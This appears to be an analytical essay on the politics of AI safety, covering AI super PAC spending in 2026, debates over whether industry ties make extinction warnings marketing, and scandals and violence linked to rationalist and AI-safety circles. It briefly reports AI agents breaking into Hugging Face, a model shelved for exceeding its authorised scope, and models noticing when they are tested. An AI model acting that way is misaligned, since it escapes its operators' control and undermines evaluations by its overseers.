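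Estimates of the size of these campaigns depend on who is counting and what they count. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) compared the network's claims about its fundraising with the official record. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reported the broadcaster CNBC's calculations of spending from election filings, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gave totals after the vote.

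| Basis of the figure | Leading the Future | Groups for stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges at the launch in August 2025 | over $100 million | no figure |
| The groups' own accounts | $125 million raised in the second half of 2025 | over $63 million spent, by Public First alone |
| Official filing of the main committee | $50.3 million raised | no figure |
| CNBC's count of spending on candidates, from filings to 20 October 2026 | about $34 million | about $39 million |
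| NDTV Profit's total after the election | at least $54 million | Public First's own figure, as above |

The gaps alone do not show that anyone lied, because a pledge is not yet a donation, and Leading the Future also has two affiliated committees and a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors. But outsiders cannot easily check the larger numbers. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reported that the network had passed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group alleged this broke disclosure rules.

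Both sides could claim some success. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June 2026. He lost by 35% to 39%, although Public First's network, which supported him, had spent about $15 million. In the general election, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many had safe seats. Of these candidates, it spent the most, more than $4.1 million, on a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Many other factors affected these races, so the effect of the money can't be determined from the results.

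In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, warned that AI companies might one day promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had promoted doubt about the link between smoking and cancer. He thought most doubt about superintelligence at the time was honest. He also thought such a campaign would probably work, because the subject is so uncertain and a company could quote plenty of sincere sceptics.

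Baum was right about the motive and the money but less accurate about the message. Andreessen's essays come closest to what he described, but Leading the Future campaigned for innovation and uniform national rules, and did not need to persuade voters that superintelligence was a fantasy. The comparison with tobacco also fails because part of the AI industry openly acknowledges the danger. It has funded candidates who want stricter AI regulation and warned in a prospectus that its product might end humanity.

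The campaign also faced a backlash, which Baum's account did not emphasise. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the backlash came from both parties and led the AI political funds to change tactics, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Brockman reportedly backed out of giving another $25 million in September. Much of the public anger was about data centres and the electricity bills that people blamed on them, so casting doubt on superintelligence would not have addressed it.

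## Do ties to AI companies make the warnings less believable?

Many critics suspect that AI companies warn about human extinction in order to sell AI. They point out that many of the people who give the warnings build the technology or used to build it. They also note that a machine that could kill everyone would have to be very powerful, and customers and investors want to hear that AI is powerful. Both observations are largely correct, but they would be equally correct if the builders were sincerely frightened. Showing that the warnings are marketing would take further evidence about how the builders behave.

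### What the critics suspect

An essay in Undark says of AI scientists as well as companies that "doomsaying is great marketing." Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) gives the example of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who warned energy utilities in the summer of 2026 about an AI attack on the power grid while pitching OpenAI's products to them. Companies do sell protection against some dangers they describe, such as hacking, but nobody can sell a utility protection from human extinction, so this sales pitch doesn't explain the extinction warnings, which critics find most suspicious.

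Other critics think the warnings are a distraction. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) wrote that speculating about what the executives really believe would waste time. She argued that talk of extinction helps them avoid addressing the harm AI already does, whatever their beliefs, and that they were talking about it just as Americans across the political spectrum were turning against data centres. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argued that AI companies have flooded public debate with possible future risks. Kayser-Bril thinks this is very different from the strategy of the cigarette executives who met at a New York hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer bad scientific news by calling for more research, which Seth Baum had feared AI companies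 would copy.

A third accusation is that the companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. *The psychology of AI doom* lists this motive alongside attracting investors and getting attention. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a hostile article from the political right, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of trying to build a cartel whose compliance costs would shut out smaller competitors. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another suspicion, that the companies want to slow down because they are spending ruinous sums on a race none of them can win.

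Transformer uses the term "safety-washing" for a more elaborate pitch. A company's leaders warn that their models could be catastrophic, then reassure the public that they are the responsible ones, who do safety research. They argue that they must therefore build the models as fast as possible, before someone worse does. Even a company with sincere staff and good research can do this, because safety-washing means using the research to justify going faster.

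The science writer Philip Ball put less weight on deceit. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), he argued that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose machines nobody else can understand, and that the men now seem to believe it. He was dismayed that so few journalists questioned the builders' claims, apparently because they assumed that people who make a technology must know best. He quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who had lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Even builders who sincerely believe their warnings may know how to train a language model without knowing how governments, armies or markets would respond to a dangerous one.

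### Funders, jobs and marriages

Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* observed that the same circles include both people developing AI and people warning about it. It named rationalists, effective altruists and "long-termists", who give great weight to the far future. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, has compared the situation to oil companies founded by people worried about climate change.

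AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* compares AI safety researchers to imagined environmentalists who try to make fossil fuels cleaner. These environmentalists might go to the same parties as oil executives, and one who had worked on pipeline safety might later found a fracking company. In reality, most environmentalists avoid the industry because they don't accept that fossil fuels have an important future. Most AI safety researchers do think AI will dominate the future, so they regularly join or start AI companies, and their research often makes AI more capable. The comparison casts doubt on their judgement more than on their honesty, since the founder of a fracking company can sincerely worry about the climate and still increase the supply of oil.

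The ties are easy to document. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into groups working on "transformative AI" since January 2024. A founder and several researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, came from the companies that build them. METR had also hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations close to effective altruism. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. He later became head of safety at the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

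Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these conflicts in good faith, but they could still bias a watchdog in either direction. An evaluator who hopes to return to OpenAI has a reason to play down its models' flaws, while one who depends on a donor worried about extinction has a reason to exaggerate them. Critics who complain about "ties" in general often don't say which bias they suspect. The marketing theory assumes a third kind of bias, in which a company gains because its own people exaggerate the danger.

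### Testing the marketing theory

The fullest reply to the stories about hype, distraction and regulation is Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He called them all "clearly false". That is too strong, but he has good evidence against the simplest ones.

Altman, Elon Musk and Amodei were discussing the dangers of AI before they founded AI companies, so the companies did not invent the fear. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk was talking about "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky by 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. The fear could still have become commercially useful later. Altman suggested how in June 2015, when he said that AI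 would probably end the world but that "in the meantime there will be great companies", a remark some people call a joke.

The marketing theory also implies that people with no company to promote should worry less. Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Field's figure of roughly 40% counted only researchers who put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, and many people answer such questions with a round 10%. The Undark essay points out that academics can gain from hype too, since alarm makes their subject seem important and may bring in grants. But they do not share in OpenAI's revenue, so it is hard to explain their worry as a plan to increase it.

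Some people who would profit from AI hype don't warn of extinction. Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried. Marc Andreessen invests in AI and calls the fear a category error. If talk of extinction reliably raised money, both men would be acting against their own financial interests.

A company that wanted to spread the fear would also encourage its employees to talk about it. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, interviewed current and former employees of AI companies about extinction. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz noted that most people in such interviews tend to be former employees, because current ones face cultural pressure to keep quiet and sometimes can't get permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff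 searched research for anything unflattering before publication. Another former researcher there said it was much easier to publish claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides. A company may still like warnings that its chief executive can control but dislike those from its staff, so this evidence counts mainly against the theory that any alarm is good publicity.

Lennard acknowledged that AI stocks had fallen during the warnings of September 2026. The drop is weak evidence against the theory that fear raises share prices, because it covers only a few days of trading and investors could have sold for many other reasons.

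Critics make a stronger case when they compare what the companies say with what they give up. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* complained that, apart from the occasional resignation, the people who predict doom go on building AI. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted by Common Dreams, noted that Wang did not offer to slow Meta down or ask the government to do so. By then Altman and Amodei had both called for a slower pace, but *We Did Warn You*, a satirical blog post by therandomarchivist (2026), cited an October Washington Post report that found little evidence of an industry-wide slowdown. The satirist suspected that the executives' fears were genuine and that they also wanted to be remembered for how worried they had been.

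The evidence on regulation is also mixed. Large companies can usually bear the cost of new rules more easily than small ones, so a request for regulation deserves suspicion even when the danger is real. But the companies have not pursued a common plan. Anthropic gave money to a political network that wanted stricter rules, while OpenAI's president helped fund its main opponent. By Dossier's own account, the campaign for a slower pace provoked President Trump into demanding a faster one, so if the executives were trying to capture the government, they began by antagonizing it.

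### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A warning is more convincing when the speaker loses something by giving it. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI for about three years on pre-training, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and said this was "not a marketing stunt".

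Coxon told Mills (2026), in the Axios interview *Scoop*, that people should believe him because he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. The company's employees had to stay six months before they owned any of their shares, and Coxon left after four. Other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety, but after years of work, when they presumably already owned their shares. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, Coxon had also considered moving to a safety job at Anthropic but decided that even this would make him "complicit in the race".

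He did keep his shares in OpenAI, which could make him rich if the company goes public in 2027 as planned. At Stanford University on 9 November, he called them "blood money" but said he liked money. After people ridiculed him online, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported the promise but not which organisations he had in mind. The shares weaken his claim to have no financial interest in AI, but his resignation still doesn't look like a sales technique, because he attacked OpenAI in the same post.

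Some people still doubted Coxon's motives after he resigned. PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026), a partisan article, treated the rapid spread of his post as a sign that activists had orchestrated a campaign. Coxon had met Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague who now warns about AI full time, and Kokotajlo had told him that leaving was right. Many people consult a former colleague before they resign, so the meeting isn't evidence of a plot. But giving up money shows only that someone isn't acting for that money, and Coxon could still have political reasons for exaggerating.

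Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared the pressure would make it cut corners later. His claim about what his colleagues believed was easier to check. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He kept his job, so he gave up less than Coxon did, but it is hard to see how a company profits when a senior employee announces that it doesn't know how to control its future product.

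Geoffrey Hinton probably gave up less money by leaving Google in 2023 than Coxon did by leaving, because Hinton was 75 and had a long career behind him. He said he left so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. Warning people that the methods that made him famous might destroy them seems unlikely to protect his reputation, though a cynic could answer that it also makes his work seem more important. Alexander counts him among the experts with no tie to a big AI company, which has been true only since he left Google.

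### A letter that the companies liked

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. Their reason was that competition makes companies and countries unwilling to slow down alone.

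More than 1,200 employees eventually signed the open letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, admired the wording that made this possible. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, avoided words such as "pause", and did not spell out the threat of extinction, so someone who opposed a slowdown could still sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, and that he preferred a planned response to a panicked one.

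The signatories ran little risk of annoying their employers. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among them. In *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reports that OpenAI told CNN it agreed with the idea of pacing, and that Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment.

An earlier employee letter was much more confrontational. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) attributed such successes partly to the shortage of skilled AI staff, who could do an employer real harm by leaving. The Maven signatories used that power against their own company's plans, whereas those who signed in 2026 asked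 a government to act and did not threaten to stop work if it refused.

The companies' approval of the letter could reflect either sincere concern or self-interest. Executives who feared an uncontrolled acceleration, but also feared losing to a competitor, would want somebody to restrain all the companies at once. So would executives who wanted rules that suited the largest companies, or a truce in a ruinously expensive race. The letter is better evidence that many employees take rapid automation seriously than that their employers will sacrifice anything to slow it.

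OpenAI made a real sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up sales, at least for a time, and suffered some embarrassment. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, so the company had good legal reasons to keep another unreliable one off the market. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes put control ahead of a release date, which a company using safety purely as advertising would be less likely to do. It is little evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders expect extinction.

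### Sincerity and truth

A statement against the speaker's interest is good evidence that the speaker believes it, because people usually lie for their own benefit. To judge whether the belief is true, we also need to know how the speaker came to hold it. People have given up careers and fortunes for false religions, so a sacrifice shows only that the person making it is sincere.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the researchers in Coxon's circles would worry about extinction if the danger were real, and 60% would worry even if it were not, because they had read the same books and talked to the same people. Learning that one of them is sincerely worried then multiplies the odds of real danger by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a listener who started at 10% should move to about 14%. A second worried researcher from the same circles would add less, since the two may share a mistake. Agreement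 from outsiders with different training and friends would be much stronger evidence, because fewer of them would worry without good reason.

Coxon's job let him see how unreleased models behaved and hear what his colleagues said to one another. He told Mills that models noticing they were being tested had become "just a daily fact", a claim other people can check with experiments. But his prediction that AI might kill everyone by 2030 depends on future inventions and on how institutions respond to them, and his work on pre-training gave him no special knowledge of those. Bender's question about expertise is therefore a better objection to Coxon than the charge of marketing is. It applies equally to builders who say that everything will be fine.

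### Rules for an independent group

An advocacy group can remove some of its critics' easier arguments, most simply by saying who pays for its work, as Transformer did in its article on insularity. A useful disclosure would also cover shares that staff still own, close personal relationships with people at companies or funders, and any agreement not to criticise a former employer. Readers would want to know if a writer had signed such an agreement. Kokotajlo refused to sign one when he left OpenAI in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

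Charities that refuse donations from AI companies can still be influenced by the industry's wealth, because much of it reaches charities through individuals. If Coxon keeps his promise, the groups he chooses will receive shares whose value depends on OpenAI's success. They could sell the shares immediately so that they no longer have a stake in the price, or decline them and do less work.

Rules on changing jobs also have a drawback. A watchdog could require new employees to sell their shares and stay away from evaluations of their former employer for a year or two, and bar its evaluators from negotiating for jobs with a company they are testing. But few people understand the most advanced models, and many of them learned about those models inside the companies, so a strict rule might leave a watchdog independent but unable to do its job. The watchdog could instead let former employees advise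 on a test and have someone else write the conclusions.

Outside review matters most when the reviewers don't already share the group's views. A public hearing lets people outside the field question a warning. In October 2026 the speaker of New York City's council asked Coxon to testify alongside representatives of large AI companies while the council considered a package of AI safeguard bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). But council members can't test a model themselves, so they would still need reviewers with technical skill and no stake in the answer.

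There is little evidence that any of these measures makes the public trust AI safety groups more. Transformer suggests that peer review and formal credentials help to explain Americans' high confidence in scientists, but scientists differ from campaigners in many other ways. Disclosure can even backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who were rewarded when people guessed high exaggerated more if they had to disclose this, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

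Independence must also be visible to people who are already suspicious. When Amodei and Altman offered to let outside evaluators into their companies, Dossier dismissed the evaluators as like-minded members of the same San Francisco circle. Many of METR's staff do come from that circle, so the complaint was partly fair. It would be much less fair if a company let a sceptic such as LeCun choose some of the evaluators.

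## Which fringe associations do damage, and does distancing work?

Critics also judge the singularity communities by associations that have little to do with AI firms. Journalists have connected the communities with frozen bodies, a racist email, a huge financial fraud and several killings. These mostly involved different people, although a reader who sees them in one list could easily conclude that the same people were behind them all. An organisation's staff represent it, but someone who posts in its public chat room has only had contact with it, and a stranger who has read the same books may never have met its staff. The organisation can dismiss an employee or ban a user, but it can do very little about the stranger.

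### Odd interests

Cryonics is the storage of a dead person's body or head in liquid nitrogen, in the hope that doctors will one day revive the person. Nobody has ever done this. Yudkowsky has signed up for it, and in 2013 British newspapers reported that Bostrom and two of his Oxford colleagues had too. Their interest is connected to their views on AI. Someone who expects machines to become far cleverer than people may also expect them to solve problems that today's doctors can't, so cryonics can look like a bet worth making. But a listener who has not yet heard the argument about AI may decide that these people cannot accept death. Transhumanism makes a similar impression for similar reasons. Neither interest hurts anyone, and some early donors, including Thiel, shared them, so hiding them might also have lost the advocates support.

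In the autumn of 2026, Singal's *Will AI Kill You?* mentioned the polyamory and sex parties of some Berkeley rationalists and argued that none of this is a reason to discount what they say about AI. Singal gives money to effective altruist causes and warns readers that he may be biased. He was answering a New York Times column in which the computer scientist Cal Newport contrasted the rationalists with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. Singal points out that Huang has more reason than anyone to want people calm. Newport also made a better argument, which doesn't depend on how the rationalists live. He wrote that they always talk about AI in this way, so their doing so now doesn't show that they have seen evidence other people haven't.

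The strangest of these associations became well known because Yudkowsky tried to suppress it. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, though benevolent, might punish people who had known it was possible but hadn't helped build it, because the prospect of punishment would give them a reason to help. The argument, later called Roko's basilisk, depends on unusual ideas about decision theory, and few people on the site accepted it. Yudkowsky rebuked Roko, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for about five years. He later said that he hadn't believed the argument, but thought it foolish to publish an idea that might harm the people who read it. In 2014 Slate called Roko's basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time, and some people who had never visited LessWrong came to know it as the site whose members feared a vengeful AI.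 The idea would probably have attracted much less attention if Yudkowsky had left the post up and replied with a refutation.

### An email and a grant

In January 2023 Bostrom publicly apologized for an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996. In it he claimed that black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur while discussing how others would hear such a claim. He said he was publishing the email himself because he had heard that someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material. He called the email disgusting and repudiated it, but also wrote that whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was outside his expertise. Many readers thought his failure to reject the claim was worse than the old email. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words. Oxford University investigated and, according to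 a letter Bostrom later quoted, concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

Bostrom's faculty began restricting his institute in 2020, more than two years before the email came out, so the scandal alone doesn't explain the institute's closure in 2024. It may have weakened support for the institute when it needed help. The email isn't evidence about whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous, but it gives people a reason to hesitate before accepting Bostrom's views on what sort of future humanity should want.

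The same month, the Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo reported that the Future of Life Institute had offered $100,000 to a foundation linked to Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. The brother of Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had written for the paper. The institute said that it had withdrawn the offer in November 2022, after further checks and before any journalist asked about it, and that it had never paid any money. This is a good defence against the charge of funding extremists but a weaker one against the charge of carelessness, because reading the newspaper for a few hours before sending the letter of intent would have prevented the story.

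The damage seems to have been brief. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months, and tens of thousands of people signed it, including Bengio and Musk. Some signers may not have heard about the Swedish grant, while others presumably knew and thought the letter's subject mattered more.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was an effective altruist and said he had become rich to give his money away. In February 2022 his foundation set up the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and listed AI safety among its priorities. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism who had encouraged Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn money for charity, advised the fund. FTX, which had let Bankman-Fried's trading firm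 use its customers' deposits, collapsed that November. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

FTX did more measurable damage than cryonics or an old email could. Researchers lost grants they were counting on, and some wondered whether they would have to return money they had already spent. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to pay back nearly $27 million. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million from FTX, and in 2023 the people handling FTX's bankruptcy went to court for more information about the payments.

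Bankman-Fried was also much closer to effective altruism than a stranger with similar ideas would have been. He was the movement's most famous donor, and its leaders had praised him in public. They said afterwards that he had deceived them, which is easy to believe, since he also deceived professional investors. But Time reported in March 2023 that former colleagues had warned several of those leaders about his conduct years earlier. Critics also asked whether a philosophy that recommends taking large risks for large expected benefits had encouraged him to gamble. That is a fair question about effective altruism, though nobody can answer it from one case.

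The general public mostly did not notice FTX's connection to effective altruism. Surveys by Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, found that only a small share of Americans knew what effective altruism was, before or after the collapse, while satisfaction fell among effective altruists themselves. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil", though the official did not attribute this to FTX alone. A scandal of this kind does harm mainly among people who already know the organisations' names, including the donors and officials whom the organisations most need.

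### Violence

The deadliest case grew out of the rationalist community's events. Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, gathered a small group around radical veganism, decision theory and a private theory about the two halves of the brain. The group fell out with the centre and with MIRI, and in November 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest outside one of the centre's events. Between November 2022 and January 2025, six people died in incidents that the authorities connected with people from this circle, whom newspapers call the Zizians. The dead were a landlord in California, a couple in Pennsylvania, a Border Patrol agent in Vermont, and two associates of the group, both shot in confrontations. Prosecutors brought murder charges over the deaths of the landlord and the agent.

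These were not attacks on behalf of AI safety. The landlord, for example, had been trying to evict some of the group. But its members had met through the rationalist community and taken some of its ideas to extremes, so the connection was more than chance. Some other rationalists had excluded LaSota from events and published warnings about the group years before most of the killings. This protected people at those events, but not outsiders like the landlord, who was probably unfamiliar with rationalist ideas.

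The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home was more directly connected with AI but much less connected with any organisation. Before dawn on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to shatter the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. According to court filings cited in the Associated Press's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026), his writings described AI as a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". In May he pleaded not guilty to state charges, including attempted murder, that carry 19 years to life in prison. His lawyers said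 he was having an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

Moreno-Gama had belonged to PauseAI's public chat server on Discord for about two years and had posted 34 messages there. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had no role in the group, took part in no campaigns and attended no events. None of his messages explicitly called for violence, although moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quotes a December 2025 post in which he wrote that "it's time to actually act". On these facts, he was a visitor to PauseAI rather than one of its activists, though he apparently shared its belief that AI could kill everyone.

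### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the communities' associations reveal what they really believe. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024) takes its name from the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were the transhumanists whose mailing list Bostrom sent his email to, and modern cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space. Gebru and Torres group the seven together because many people have belonged to several of them and because, in their view, all seven lead towards the same technological utopia.

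Gebru and Torres trace this bundle back to eugenics, the movement to improve the human race by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, among the things that might ruin humanity's future. On this account, his email looks more like a product of that history than a young man's lapse. Gebru and Torres conclude that the race to build AGI and the campaign to make it safe come from the same project. They want engineers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can test such systems properly.

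The usual reply is that an idea can be true even if its supporters hold objectionable views. Francis Galton and Ronald Fisher were eugenicists who developed much of modern statistics, and their methods still work. Likewise, a machine might resist being switched off regardless of Huxley's views on eugenics. This reply works against anyone who uses the associations to argue that AI is harmless. But Gebru and Torres mainly make a claim about what the communities want, and their members' history and writings are relevant to that. Someone who hopes to fill the galaxy with digital minds may accept risks to living people that most of those people would refuse.

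A better objection is that the views in the bundle are only loosely connected. An effective altruist who buys malaria nets may have no opinion about space, and Yudkowsky wants governments to stop companies from building the machines that others in the bundle long for. James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, has complained with a co-author that the critique resembles a conspiracy theory and overlooks left-wing transhumanists like himself. Hinton and Bengio began to worry about AI after long careers in machine learning, not through involvement with the extropians. The critique works best against people who have put the views in question in writing, and it is a poor guide to the beliefs of someone who has only signed an open letter about AI.

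Distancing cannot do much about Gebru and Torres's critique, because they would see a public break with transhumanism as concealment. An organisation that rejects eugenic ideas can say so and explain whose interests it counts when it talks about humanity's future. Readers can then compare its grants and policies with what it said.

### Condemnation and rules

The Future of Life Institute condemned the attack on Altman's house the day it happened, calling it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reported that groups that warn about AI had condemned the violence, and it repeated PauseAI's account of the 34 messages. Prompt statements therefore got the facts into the coverage, but they did not stop some commentators from calling the suspect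 a PauseAI activist. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, had to answer questions about the firebombing after flying to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meet members of Congress.

PauseAI also volunteered that, after it banned Moreno-Gama following the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages. The group normally does this with banned users, but the moderator stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need the messages. The disclosure was slightly embarrassing, but the deletions would have looked like a cover-up if a journalist had discovered them first.

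Rules on violent speech had a clear but limited effect. Stop AI, a smaller group that protests at the offices of AI companies, said that Moreno-Gama had joined its public forum some months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. The rule kept violent talk off the forum and gave Stop AI a good answer for reporters, but as far as anyone knows, it did not help the man who had asked. A moderator who gets such a question could also ask privately why the person wants to know, and the group could decide in advance what would make it call the police.

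Expulsion has the same limitation. Elmore told Goldman that she had removed Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. The two founded Stop AI in 2024. In November 2025, during an internal dispute, Kirchner allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders and reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared. Callers warned police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. By April 2026 nobody had found him. Stop AI said it had removed both founders in 2025.

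PauseAI could truthfully say that Kirchner had left long before. But it also argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Every expulsion leaves one more person in roughly that position. Groups still have to remove dangerous members, if only to protect the others, but shifting bad press to another organisation is not enough to make an expulsion a success.

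### The dismissal of John Sherman

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a television journalist and the host of a podcast about AI risk, to take the subject to ordinary families. It dismissed him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced from his podcast in which he said the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' laboratories and "burn them down". The center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people who learned of the risk would reasonably want to shut the companies down.

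The Center for AI Safety had known that it was hiring a blunt speaker. Its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, quoted his warning that extinction meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". The center was therefore willing to publish a description of mass death under its own name, but not one of arson. That distinction is sensible, but the center should have checked his podcast for remarks that crossed it before announcing the appointment.

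Some of the center's allies thought it had given in to a pressure campaign. On the Effective Altruism Forum, dirk wrote in *dirk's quick takes* that the dismissal made the campaigners look as if they had a valid point. Another commenter thought people needed to say what Sherman had said, but perhaps at a different organisation, since an advocacy group must also build alliances. A third called his words perilously close to inciting violence. dirk objected that in American law incitement requires a call for violence in the near future, and Sherman had not called for violence at all. dirk is right about the law, but an employer can reasonably expect more from a national spokesman than obeying it. The third commenter was worried about how unstable listeners might react, and on 22 November 2025 added a note that events had since confirmed the warning, apparently referring to the threat against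 OpenAI.

The center is no longer answerable for Sherman, but he now runs two organisations that warn the public about AI, and Transformer describes his warnings as still rather hyperbolic. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) gave the job of public engagement to Rochelle Nadhiri, a communications strategist who had worked at Meta and Robinhood. Dismissing Sherman may have reassured officials and donors, but the center also lost a speaker with a large following, and nobody has measured whether the dismissal did more good than harm.

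### Separate organisations, silence and denial

PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI are legally and practically distinct, and Elmore stressed that the suspect had posted on PauseAI's global server, not in her own group's organising channels. That distinction matters when deciding who was responsible, but the three names look nearly the same to a newspaper reader, and Fortune's headline introduced "Pause AI and Stop AI" together as groups facing questions. Separation works better when the organisations also do recognisably different things, as when the Singularity Institute moved its rationality training to a new body. Shared funding still connects organisations. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, so a critic can link a post on PauseAI's Discord server to the institute.

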